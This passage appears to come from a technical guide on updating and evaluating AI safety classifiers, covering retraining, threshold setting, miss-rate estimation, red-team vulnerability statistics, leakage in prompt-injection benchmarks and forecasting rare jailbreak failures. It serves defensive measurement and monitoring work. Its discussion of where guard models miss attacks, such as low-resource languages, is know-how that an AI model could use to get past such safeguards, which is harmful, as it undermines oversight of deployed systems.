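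The repair was incomplete, since agreement on advice and boundaries stayed slightly below the original model's. The figures come from one training run per version, and the 3,000 replies used for the comparison seem to include most of the training examples. Even so, a team can easily check for the mistake before training by comparing each type of failure's share of the final mixture with its share of real traffic.

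### Fine-tuning, replay and retraining

Fine-tuning a classifier on the new examples alone takes fewer resources than other ways of updating it, but the classifier may lose some of its earlier abilities. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a very small language model on four tasks in turn, including adding numbers and sorting digits. As it learnt each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

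Replay prevents this by mixing in older data:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on old data

The constant λ sets how strongly training protects the old behaviour. For the second term, Marek and colleagues had the model generate text resembling its earlier training data, and this nearly eliminated forgetting. The method worked best when the loss penalised any change in the model's predictions on that text. For a classifier, this penalty should also reduce negative flips. A safety team would have to leave known misses out of the replayed data, or the penalty would preserve them too.

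Replay can't add capacity to a model. A model with 6 million parameters, trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. Small guard models trained on a lot of text might face the same trade-off.

Old data can even help with the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on Basque, a language that makes up about 0.035% of a large web archive. Mixing in general text raised accuracy on Basque questions by 2%. In smaller experiments, mixing in old data helped most when the model had seen little of the target material before, as is usual with a rare slice. If a fraction ρ of the training steps uses old data, training takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as long, so an even mixture doubles the training time. These experiments used general language models, and the benefit may be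 different for a classifier.

Some teams try to limit forgetting by training fewer parameters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) used it to update a guard model on newly detected attacks. The model kept a median F1 score of 85% on familiar prompts, plus or minus 0.4%. But in Marek and colleagues' experiment on mathematical text, LoRA learnt less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. AdaptiveGuard may have forgotten so little because it needed a median of only two update steps per attack.

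Another option, described in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), is to train a separate classifier for each new threat and leave the existing ones unchanged. A router then sends each input to a classifier, so a harmful input can still get through if the router sends it to the wrong one.

Retraining on all the data, old and new, takes the most computation. Teams usually start again from the same pretrained language model, and rarely from random parameters. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update its guard model. For each new threat it generates about 4,000 examples, keeps some of them, and retrains a 1.7-billion-parameter model on everything kept so far. Training takes about six hours on eight high-end processors. The new version goes live only if its F1 is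 at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one.

The model first learnt to detect requests rewritten in classical Chinese, and its F1 on them stayed between 95% and 97% for the rest of the six rounds. F1 rose on five of six general benchmarks and fell from 77.0% to 76.8% on the other. Ming and colleagues report better final results than AdaptiveGuard's on all six threats, but AdaptiveGuard's detector never flagged two of them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining.

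They also tested which new examples to keep. An example counts as hard if the deployed model gets it wrong at least once in eight tries, or if the model's average confidence is 80% or less.

| New examples kept | Gambling: F1 | Gambling: false-alarm rate | Role-play: F1 | Role-play: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 | 97.3% | 2.0% | 98.5% | 1.4% |
| Hard examples only | 90.1% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
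| Hard examples and some easy ones | 98.6% | 1.5% | 98.4% | 1.7% |

The hard gambling examples were mostly harmful and the hard role-play examples mostly harmless, so a training set of only hard examples misrepresented the threat. Adding easy examples, with more from the class the model already handled well, fixed this and still left out at least 30% of the batch.

Sangfor reports that the system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages. A team fixing its classifier for the rare language in the running example will therefore probably need native speakers, whichever training method it uses.

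### Correcting for the base rate

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an exchange x is harmful are

P(harmful | x) / P(harmless | x) = [p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless)] × [π / (1 − π)]

where π is the base rate. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a score expressed as log-odds has one part that depends on the exchange and another that depends only on the base rate. To adapt the score s to real traffic, the team subtracts the training log-odds and adds the deployment log-odds:

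s_deploy = s_train − ln[π_train / (1 − π_train)] + ln[π_deploy / (1 − π_deploy)]

If half the training set is harmful, the subtracted term is ln 1 = 0. At a deployment base rate of 1 in 100,000, the added term is ln(0.00001 / 0.99999), so the correction is about −11.5. An exchange that scores 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6, which the correction lowers to −6.9, a probability of about 0.1%. An exchange would need an uncorrected score of 0.99999 to have an even chance of being harmful.

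The correction moves every exchange by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order. In practice, it is useful for working out what happens to an old threshold. If the previous training set was 10% harmful and the new one is 50% harmful, an exchange that used to score 0.5 will score 0.9, even if the classifier has learnt nothing new about it.

The formula works only if the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, even if the share of each class changes. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift. The scores must also be calibrated, but Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) point out in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that those of modern neural networks are not. Recalibrating is difficult at such extreme scores, because checking that a score of 0.99999 is right would take several hundred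 thousand held-out examples with scores near that value.

### Setting the threshold on real traffic

Targeted data breaks the condition about inputs within a class. In the running example's traffic, the rare language accounts for 10% of harmful exchanges but only 1% of harmless ones, so the language alone multiplies the odds of harm by ten. In the training set it accounts for 1.6% of both, which gives the classifier no basis for treating the language as evidence of harm. Corrected scores in the rare language will therefore be too low by ln 10, or 2.3, and the right shift for that language would be −9.2.

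The team has to set the threshold again using real traffic, because even a separate shift for each language wouldn't solve the problem. Most of the harmless rare-language examples in the training set are benign twins, written to resemble harmful requests, while most harmless traffic is small talk and homework. A formula based on class shares can't account for that difference.

Setting the threshold takes very little labelling, because nearly all real traffic is harmless. The team can score a million recent exchanges chosen at random, of which about ten will be harmful, and put the threshold just below the 500th highest score. The classifier will then flag about 0.05% of traffic, as before. The sample would contain only about 10,000 exchanges in the rare language. At a rate of 0.05%, five of those would be flagged, which is too few to set a separate threshold for that language. To set one,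 the team could use ten days of traffic in the language, which would give a million exchanges and 500 flags.

The new threshold sets the false-alarm rate but gives no information about recall. It also can't repair a classifier that ranks harmless exchanges above harmful ones, which was the problem with the first aipsy-judge mixture.

### Probes trained on a few positives

A team that has only a handful of harmful examples and can't wait for more can still train a probe on a larger model's internal activations. The probe has much less to learn because the larger model has already learnt to represent language. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam in emails and dishonest answers from a chatbot, using between 1 and 10 positive examples.

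They compared balanced training sets with sets that also used all the available negatives, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty. The table shows how adding the extra negatives changed recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, averaged over the five best types of probe.

| Test | 1 to 10 positives | 50 to 150 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +9.3 points | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | +3.4 points | +4.1 points |
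| Spam text messages, after training on emails | −3.1 points | −5.9 points |

The extra negatives helped on the kind of data the probes had trained on, but lowered recall when the spam was in text messages. A probe trained on one style of harmful request might likewise do worse on another. For the linear probes, Tyagi and Heimersheim also weighted the loss to balance the classes. These probes are simple and have an L2 penalty, so the class weights should keep their effect.

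Doubling the number of spam examples by adding ones written by a language model raised recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling it with real examples. Performance fell when generated examples brought the total to 10 or 20 times the original number, probably because the probes had begun to learn the language model's style.

The word "reliable" in the title overstates the evidence. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only examples that the larger model had already classified correctly, which made the tests easier, and they describe spam as a relatively simple concept for such models. Half of each test set was positive, so the results don't show how a probe would perform at a realistic base rate. A false-alarm rate of 1% would mean 1,000 false alarms a day in the rare language alone, compared with about 50 now. That is too many for a filter that blocks users, but it would be acceptable in the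 first stage of a cascade like Anthropic's.

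## Measuring error rates on rare inputs

After retraining the classifier and setting the threshold, the team knows how often the classifier flags harmless exchanges, but not how many harmful ones it still misses. Misses are so rare that a test may find none only because it was too small.

### The rule of three

If a classifier misses a share m of harmful inputs, a test on n independent harmful examples will contain no misses with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of m that makes this probability 5%:

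(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three (the 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20). To show that a miss rate is below 1%, the team needs 299 harmful examples with no misses. In the rare language of the running example, that is all the harmful traffic from 30 days.

A good classifier can easily fail such a test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of classifying 299 examples without a miss. A test that allows one miss needs 473 examples to show the same thing, and a test that allows two needs 628. The team has to choose the size of the test in advance, because the bound doesn't hold if the team keeps adding examples until the result looks good.

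For the rare language, the team only needs to know whether the repair halved the miss rate from 60% to 30%. Suppose the team held out 50 real harmful exchanges and the new classifier misses 15 of them. The 95% interval for the miss rate is then about 19% to 44%. This is good evidence of an improvement, but the true reduction may be much larger or smaller than planned. Running the old classifier on the same 50 exchanges would give a more precise comparison.

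These calculations also assume that the test examples are a random sample of the harmful exchanges. If the offline judge found every test example, the result applies only to the kinds of harm the judge can detect.

### Sampling traffic at random

Random traffic avoids that bias but contains very few misses. With 7.8 misses among 10 million exchanges, the team would have to label about 1.3 million exchanges to expect one miss, which would take 641 days at 2,000 exchanges a day. To estimate the total number of misses to within 50%, the team would need to observe about 16 misses, which means labeling roughly 20 million exchanges, or two full days of traffic.

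If the team wants to calculate recall, it will spend nearly all of this effort counting the misses. Reviewers can count the catches by reading the roughly 5,000 exchanges the classifier flags each day, but the misses are scattered among the exchanges it doesn't flag.

### Stratified and importance sampling

Two standard methods direct more labels to places where misses are likely, then correct for having done so. In stratified sampling, the team divides the traffic into groups, or strata, and samples each one separately. If stratum j contains a share wⱼ of the traffic, the estimated miss rate is

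Σⱼ wⱼ × (misses found in stratum j / nⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of labels in that stratum. Here the miss rate is a share of all traffic, so multiplying it by 10 million gives the number of misses a day.

In importance sampling, the team gives each exchange x its own probability q(x) of being drawn, typically higher if the classifier was unsure about it. The estimate is

(1/n) Σₖ z(xₖ) × p(xₖ) / q(xₖ)

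where z is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability under plain random sampling. If the team makes an exchange 100 times as likely to be drawn, a miss found there counts as a hundredth of a miss. The ideal q would draw nothing but misses, which the team could arrange only if it already knew where they were.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two methods. The researchers, who work at Amazon, use importance sampling inside each stratum:

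Σⱼ wⱼ × (1/nⱼ) Σₖ z(xⱼₖ) × pⱼ(xⱼₖ) / qⱼ(xⱼₖ)

The estimate is right on average if the draws are independent, every exchange has some chance of selection, and the weighted results have a finite variance. The team allocates labels to each stratum in proportion to its size. In theory, the team could do better by allocating more labels to strata where errors vary more, but Marsigli and Lopez de Haro consider this impractical because measuring the variation would take many labels.

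They tested the method on data where they knew every label. The table shows how many times smaller the method's mean squared error was than the error from labeling the same number of randomly chosen inputs.

| Data | Errors in the data | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
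| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast tumours | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Handwritten digits (a smaller set) | 3.78% | 80 | not given | 3.44 | 2.20 |

In the first row, 500 labels are as informative as about 3,160 random ones. Combining the methods helped on the tumour data, where importance sampling alone did worse than random sampling. A team will probably see smaller gains in practice, because the table gives selected results from a larger search over strata and sampling probabilities, and a team without labels can't run that search.

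On the smaller set of digits, the combined method did worse than importance sampling alone. Proportional allocation can cause this, because the team can't move labels from a stratum with few errors to one with many. Suppose one half of the traffic has an error rate of 10% and the other half has no errors. Importance sampling that draws 90% of its n labels from the bad half, at random within it, has a variance of about 0.025/n. The combined method must split its labels evenly and has a variance of 0.045/n. The combined method is better in this case according to the paper's formula for choosing between the methods, so the formula appears to contain a mistake.

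Proportional allocation would also give the rare language only 20 of every 2,000 labels. A safety team can instead set a minimum number of labels for each language. The estimate is still correct on average if the team weights each language by its true share of traffic.

### How many misses a clean sample allows

Even a sixfold gain would reduce the 20 million labels to about 3.2 million. The proprietary data had errors in 0.44% of cases, more than 5,000 times the share of misses in the running example.

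Suppose, more favourably than in the earlier figures, that the 2,000 exchanges just below the threshold contain six of the 7.8 daily misses. Reviewers label all 2,000 and find those six, then label 5,000 exchanges chosen at random from the remaining 10 million and find no misses. By the rule of three, up to 0.06% of the remainder could still be misses, or about 6,000 a day, so the team can't show that it has found most of the misses, even though it has.

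The usual estimate does not show this. Each miss found among the 5,000 would count as 2,000 misses in the remainder. With only 1.8 misses there, the sample would contain one about once in 1,100 tries, and the team would then report 2,006 misses. In nearly all the other tries, it would report exactly six. The average over many tries is the correct 7.8, but no single try would produce that number. The team should therefore report the upper bound along with the estimate.

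Recall is easier to measure for the rare language alone. With the classifier's original figures, about 99,900 exchanges in that language get through each day. The offline judge flags about 505 of these, including five of the six misses. Reviewers can read all 505 and spend their other 1,495 labels on a random sample of the rest. If one day's sample contained no misses, there could still be up to about 200 more in the unflagged exchanges, but 30 days of such samples would lower that bound to about seven a day. Since the classifier catches four harmful exchanges a day in that language and the judge finds five that it missed, recall would then be between 26% and 44%. Although wide, this range is enough to show that the classifier needs work in that language.

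### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of animals in a wood by catching and marking some, releasing them, and checking how many animals in a second catch carry a mark. A team can do the same with two detectors that examine the same traffic. If detector A finds n_A harmful exchanges, detector B finds n_B, and both find m of them, the estimated total is

N ≈ n_A × n_B / m

B finds a share m/n_A of the exchanges A found. If the detectors work independently, B should find about the same share of all harmful exchanges, so n_B/N ≈ m/n_A.

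In 30 days, the rare language has 300 harmful exchanges. The original classifier catches 120 and the judge catches 250, including 100 that both catch. The formula gives 120 × 250 / 100 = 300, which matches the true total even though the two detectors together found only 270. People have to confirm the flags first, because false alarms would distort all three counts. The judge also has to grade the exchanges that the classifier flagged, because otherwise there would be no overlap to count.

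The team should record which detector found each exchange. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops a method for inspectors who didn't record their joint finds, but it needs data from several items. Capture–recapture can work with a single item, and its estimates should be more precise because it uses the joint finds. A small overlap still makes those estimates unreliable. If chance lowers the overlap from five exchanges to three, the estimate rises by two thirds.

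If both detectors miss the same kinds of harmful exchanges, the recall estimate will be too high. Suppose there were another 150 harmful exchanges that month, written in slang that neither detector catches. All three counts would stay the same and the formula would still give 300, but the true total would be 450. The team would estimate the classifier's recall at 40% when it was 27%.

This can happen even when each detector has some chance of finding every input. If half of 300 harmful exchanges are easy and half are hard, and each detector finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, each finds 180 and they share 135. The formula then gives 240 instead of 300, because both detectors tend to find the same easy exchanges and so overlap more than they would by chance. Two classifiers trained on the same data are therefore a poor pair. A probe and an external classifier should be better,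 since Anthropic's researchers found that their rankings differed more, though both may still perform poorly on the same language.

With more than two detectors, a team can use the number of exchanges that only one of them found. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016), which estimates undetected errors in data sets, uses a formula known as Chao92:

estimated total = c / (1 − f₁/n)

Here c is the number of different errors found, n is the total number of detections and f₁ is the number of errors detected exactly once. Suppose several detectors make 1,000 correct detections of 250 different errors, and 50 of those errors are detected only once. The estimated total is then 250 / 0.95, or about 263. The fraction f₁/n is the Good–Turing estimate again, so it also leaves out errors that no detector can find. A false alarm that reviewers wrongly confirm would probably come from only one detector,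 so it would raise f₁ and make the estimated total too high.

### Uncertainty in red-team results

Random sampling can't measure how a classifier will perform against attackers, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. Companies therefore report how often testers succeed. The counts of serious vulnerabilities in *Constitutional Classifiers++* show how uncertain these results can be. If vulnerabilities turned up independently at a constant rate per query, their number would follow a Poisson distribution, which gives these exact 95% intervals:

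| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The intervals for the first and last systems mostly overlap. That doesn't rule out a real difference, but a direct test is also inconclusive. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and 14 vulnerabilities fell at random among their 893,000 queries, the last system would have one or none about 15% of the time. The three later systems, which all judge replies in the context of the request, had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries combined. If they were as vulnerable as the first system, a result that low would occur about 4.5% of the time, which is some evidence that context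 helped.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because queries aren't independent trials. A tester may send thousands of queries while refining one idea, and the last succeeds only because of what the tester learnt from the others. Once an attack works, the tester can find a second one by changing it slightly. The number of separate ideas tried would better measure how much testing took place, but ideas are hard to count.

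Vulnerabilities can also be counted per hour of testing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that testers spent 1,736 hours on the final system. Finding one vulnerability in that time is consistent with a rate anywhere from one every 312 hours to one every 69,000 hours. An hour from an expert who has broken similar systems is also worth more than an hour from a beginner.

Attack success rates, which give the percentage of attempts that succeed, have related problems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on rates that aren't comparable or don't measure what they are supposed to. Suppose a single attempt works 1% of the time. A study that allows one attempt per request will report 1%, while a study that allows 100 independent attempts, and counts a success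 if any of them works, will report 63% for the same system. To compare two classifiers, a team should use the same requests, number of attempts and grading rules for each, and give the testers the same knowledge and rewards.

### Leakage between training and test data

A test also underestimates the error rate if its examples resemble the training data in ways that real traffic won't. Researchers call this leakage. It can happen without exact copies, because examples from the same source may share a format or a writer's habits.

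In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, studied probes that detect malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 public data sets. Six of the sets were entirely malicious and five, including a set of a company's old emails, were entirely benign, so a probe could do well by recognising the source of a prompt. A simple classifier that read a language model's activations identified the data set 89% of the time, or 97% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder.

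Fomin then trained probes on all but one of the data sets and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each set. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC (the chance that a malicious prompt scores higher than a benign one) was 0.912, compared with 0.997 on test examples from the same sources as the training data. The gap between ordinary cross-validation and this stricter test ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models.

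| Data set | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, source left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The size of the drop is hard to predict. InjecAgent is a set of attacks hidden in tool output. The probe caught 98.9% of them with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B. Fomin tried seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source, including reweighting and class balancing, and none closed the gap.

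Some of the fall in AUC may come from Fomin's pooling of scores from separately trained probes, since a score of 0.7 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. The best thresholds did vary widely between probes. Pooling can't explain the falls in accuracy within single data sets, although a shifted threshold could. The two accuracy columns also use different samples of each data set. Fomin adds that the test doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

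*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) takes similar precautions when comparing filters. The researchers kept nine entire data sets out of training and removed duplicates within and between data sets. After sampling, the unseen sets contained 10,327 benign prompts but only 376 malicious ones. A filter that caught all 376 could still have a miss rate of 0.8%, and its miss rate on any one kind of attack would be even less certain.

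When a team splits its examples into training and test sets, it needs to keep together those that might share a style. This means grouping red-team data by tester, as Anthropic did with its attacks, and generated data by the model and prompt that produced it. A harmful exchange and its benign counterpart also belong in the same set, as do a request and its translations.

Near-copies inside the test set cause a further problem, because they make it seem larger than it is. Suppose a team takes ten harmful requests in the rare language and has a model rewrite each of them 30 times. If the results for two rewrites of the same request have a correlation ρ, the effective number of examples is roughly

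300 / [1 + (30 − 1) × ρ]

With ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is about 19. If the classifier catches all 300 rewrites, the upper bound on its miss rate is around 15%, whereas the rule of three would give 1% for 300 independent examples.

### Forecasting rare failures from common inputs

If no input in a test causes a failure, the team can still look at how close each one came. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, uses this information to predict failures in a much larger set of inputs. The method is for chatbots, whose replies vary at random. Each query has some probability p, called the elicitation probability, of producing a given harmful reply, even if the chatbot nearly always refuses.

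These small probabilities can add up. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. But much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest p, so Jones and colleagues try to predict how high p will be for the worst query in a large deployment. They convert each probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores will often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

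ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. One query in n scores above the level where S = 1/n, so the forecast for the highest score among n queries is

ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a

and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

Suppose the worst query has a p of about one in a million in a test of 100 queries, and one in a thousand in a test of 1,000. On the line through these two points, −ln p halves each time the number of queries rises tenfold, so the forecast is about 3% for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 18% for the worst of 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries might well have produced no harmful replies.

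Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They measured the probability of one specific harmful answer because this takes much less computation than sampling and grading many replies. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000.

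| Result for the worst query | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal model of all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts from the ten highest scores were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these large errors probably involve tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. A forecast of one in a trillion when the true value is one in a hundred million is a large error on this scale, but it may not affect any decision.

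The method did better at predicting how often queries would exceed a set risk level that no test query had reached. Those forecasts were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal model. In a smaller experiment that sampled real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether the worst query would produce useful instructions more than half the time.

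The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, and the queries in both came from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users' behaviour changes or attackers adapt. The forecasts also depend heavily on ten scores, so another sample of queries could produce different forecasts.

A safety classifier would need a different score, because it usually gives the same output each time it sees an input. One option is to measure how far each harmful test example scored above the threshold, then forecast the lowest score in a larger set of harmful examples. These experiments don't show whether a classifier's scores follow the same pattern.

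### When the forecast fails, and training a model to fit it

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain why such forecasts can be badly wrong. They split the error into parts:

forecast − true value = T + C − G + a remainder

The rank term T is noise from having only a few high scores, and with the usual fitting method it tends to make the forecast too high. The curvature term C arises when the tail isn't a straight line, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. The occupancy term G arises when deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of input that the test lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low.

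The occupancy term is the main worry for a rare slice, because a test of 100 harmful exchanges could easily contain none in the rare language written in Latin letters. A line fitted to the other scores would then give no information about how the classifier handles that language in Latin letters. This is true even if the line fits well and has a narrow confidence interval, because the fit and the interval describe only the inputs in the test.

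This happens with real prompts too. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

Their remedy is to change the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. At each training step, the program splits a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. It forecasts the highest risk scores in the deployment set from the small test set, then trains the model to reduce

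Σⱼ wⱼ × (forecast of score j − actual score j)²

over the highest deployment scores, where wⱼ is the weight given to each score. The weights make each tenfold increase in deployment size count equally.

A model could reduce this error by becoming more dangerous in a predictable way. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore discards any training signal that would raise a risk score. Teams that want to change the model as little as possible can instead penalise scores that rise above their original values.

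Most of the language-model experiments used a game in which a chatbot must not reveal a password. A few prompts were much more dangerous than the rest, and a small test set usually contained none of them.

| Experiment | Reduction in squared error | Equivalent reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Password game, main method | about 60 times | about 8 times |
| Grid navigation with rare traps, main method | 14 times | 3.7 times |
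| Password game, minimal change | 4.4 times | 2.1 times |
| Toxic WildChat prompts, minimal change | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |

The last row is the closest to real use and has the smallest gain. The forecast improved on 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. In the first attempts on WildChat, both the main method and training that simply reduced the risk scores ruined the model's ordinary replies. The researchers later moved the penalty that protects those replies, and the models in the minimal-change runs still answered normally.

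In the password game, the main method also made the worst failures far less likely. Since the risk score covered only the first token of a reply, the model could have learnt to leak the password later instead. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

The trained models had up to 8 billion parameters, and the held-out sets contained only kinds of input that also appeared in training. When the small test sets came from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment sets from the others, the original squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training still reduced it by a factor of about 59, but the program needed samples of the stronger attacks. A team that has never seen the rare language in Latin letters would first have to find or write such samples.

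## Checking for regressions elsewhere

A retrained classifier that catches more harmful exchanges in the rare language may also have started making mistakes somewhere else. Engineers call such a loss a regression. To look for regressions, the team runs the old and new versions on the same labelled inputs and compares their answers one by one. It counts the negative flips, which only the old version gets right, and the positive flips, which only the new version gets right. The negative flip rate is

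NFR = (negative flips) / (all test inputs)

The change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate. A gain of one percentage point on 10,000 inputs could therefore come from 100 positive flips and no negative ones, or from 2,100 positive flips and 2,000 negative ones. Some researchers divide the number of negative flips by the number of inputs the old version got right, rather than by all inputs, which gives a higher rate.

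### How an average hides losses

Suppose an update has these effects on a test set of 10,000 inputs:

| | Inputs | Positive flips | Negative flips | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slice | 400 | 10 | 60 | −12.5 points |
| Everything else | 9,600 | 240 | 90 | +1.6 points |
| All inputs | 10,000 | 250 | 150 | +1.0 point |

McNemar's test compares two classifiers on the same inputs by counting only the flips. With b positive and c negative flips, its statistic is

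(b − c)² / (b + c) = (250 − 150)² / 400 = 25

If the update made no difference overall, each of the 400 flips would be equally likely to go either way, so the team would expect 200 positive flips, with a standard deviation of 10. The actual count of 250 is five standard deviations higher, which would happen by chance less than once in a million tries. Squaring five gives the test statistic of 25. The overall gain is therefore real, but the test doesn't measure how it is spread. On the slice alone, the statistic is 50² / 70, or about 36, which is stronger evidence of a loss there than 25 is of the overall gain.

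Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, give a 95% interval for the net number of inputs gained:

(b − c) ± 1.96 × √(n[p₊ + p₋ − (p₊ − p₋)²])

where n is the number of inputs and p₊ and p₋ are the two flip rates. For the slice, the interval runs from a loss of 8.6 points to a loss of 16.4.

Irankhah and Arif studied the effects of replacing the keyword search program in a question-answering system with a newer one. On 3,452 questions, one replacement found relevant text for 1,422 questions on which the old program had failed, and failed on 63 where the old one had succeeded. On 648 financial questions, another replacement fixed 184 and broke 28, or 9.2% of the old program's successes. The number of regressions also depends on what counts as a success. On a set of questions that need several passages, the same replacement broke 2.2% of the old successes if one relevant passage was enough,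 and 13.7% if the program had to find them all. A safety team could similarly overlook regressions if it counts any flag as correct, even when the new version puts a suicidal message in the category for violence.

### Separating real flips from chance

Some negative flips have nothing to do with the new data. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting points. Both were right 78.3% of the time, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If each was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would give a negative flip rate of about 5% with no gain in accuracy. A team can measure this effect by retraining the old classifier on the old data with a new random seed. If that version has about as many negative flips as the repaired one, the new examples probably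 didn't cause them.

Models that write out their reasoning before classifying an input may also answer differently each time. The remedy is to give each version the same input several times and compare how often it is right. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, did this with 2,000 exam questions, asking each question ten times, and used an index from clinical psychology:

RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S

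Here p is the share of the ten answers that are correct, and S estimates how much the difference would vary by chance. Cacioli treats a change as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

In an update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, asking each question once and taking the most likely answer showed 329 flips. By the index, 83 of these (25%) were not reliable changes. This method also missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%), mostly because a model can drop from 90% to 60% correct on a question without changing its most likely answer.

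These percentages are rough, because the paper's counts of reliably changed Llama questions add up to 426 in one place and 591 in another. The index is also too lenient for questions of middling difficulty, because it uses one value of S for every question, and the models got most questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong. For the Llama pair, a change of two answers in ten counts as reliable. But if a model is right half the time and hasn't changed at all, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least two about half the time. They will differ by five or more only 4% of the time, so five is a safer cutoff for a single input. With many inputs, a few differences that large are still likely by chance.

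### A release gate

A release gate is a set of conditions that a new version must meet before it replaces the old one. The team sets these conditions before it sees the results. For the repair in the running example, the gate might require that recall rise by at least 15 points in the rare language and not fall by more than two points in any other language.

Gates usually include a set of regression tests built from past failures. Each time the team repairs a failure, it adds a few similar inputs to the set and never trains on them. As the set grows, scores from different dates stop being comparable. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) follows an application whose test bank grew from 59 to 133 scenarios. Its success rate fell over 38 test runs, which the paper attributes to harder tests rather than a worse system. Running the old and new versions on the current set avoids this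 problem.

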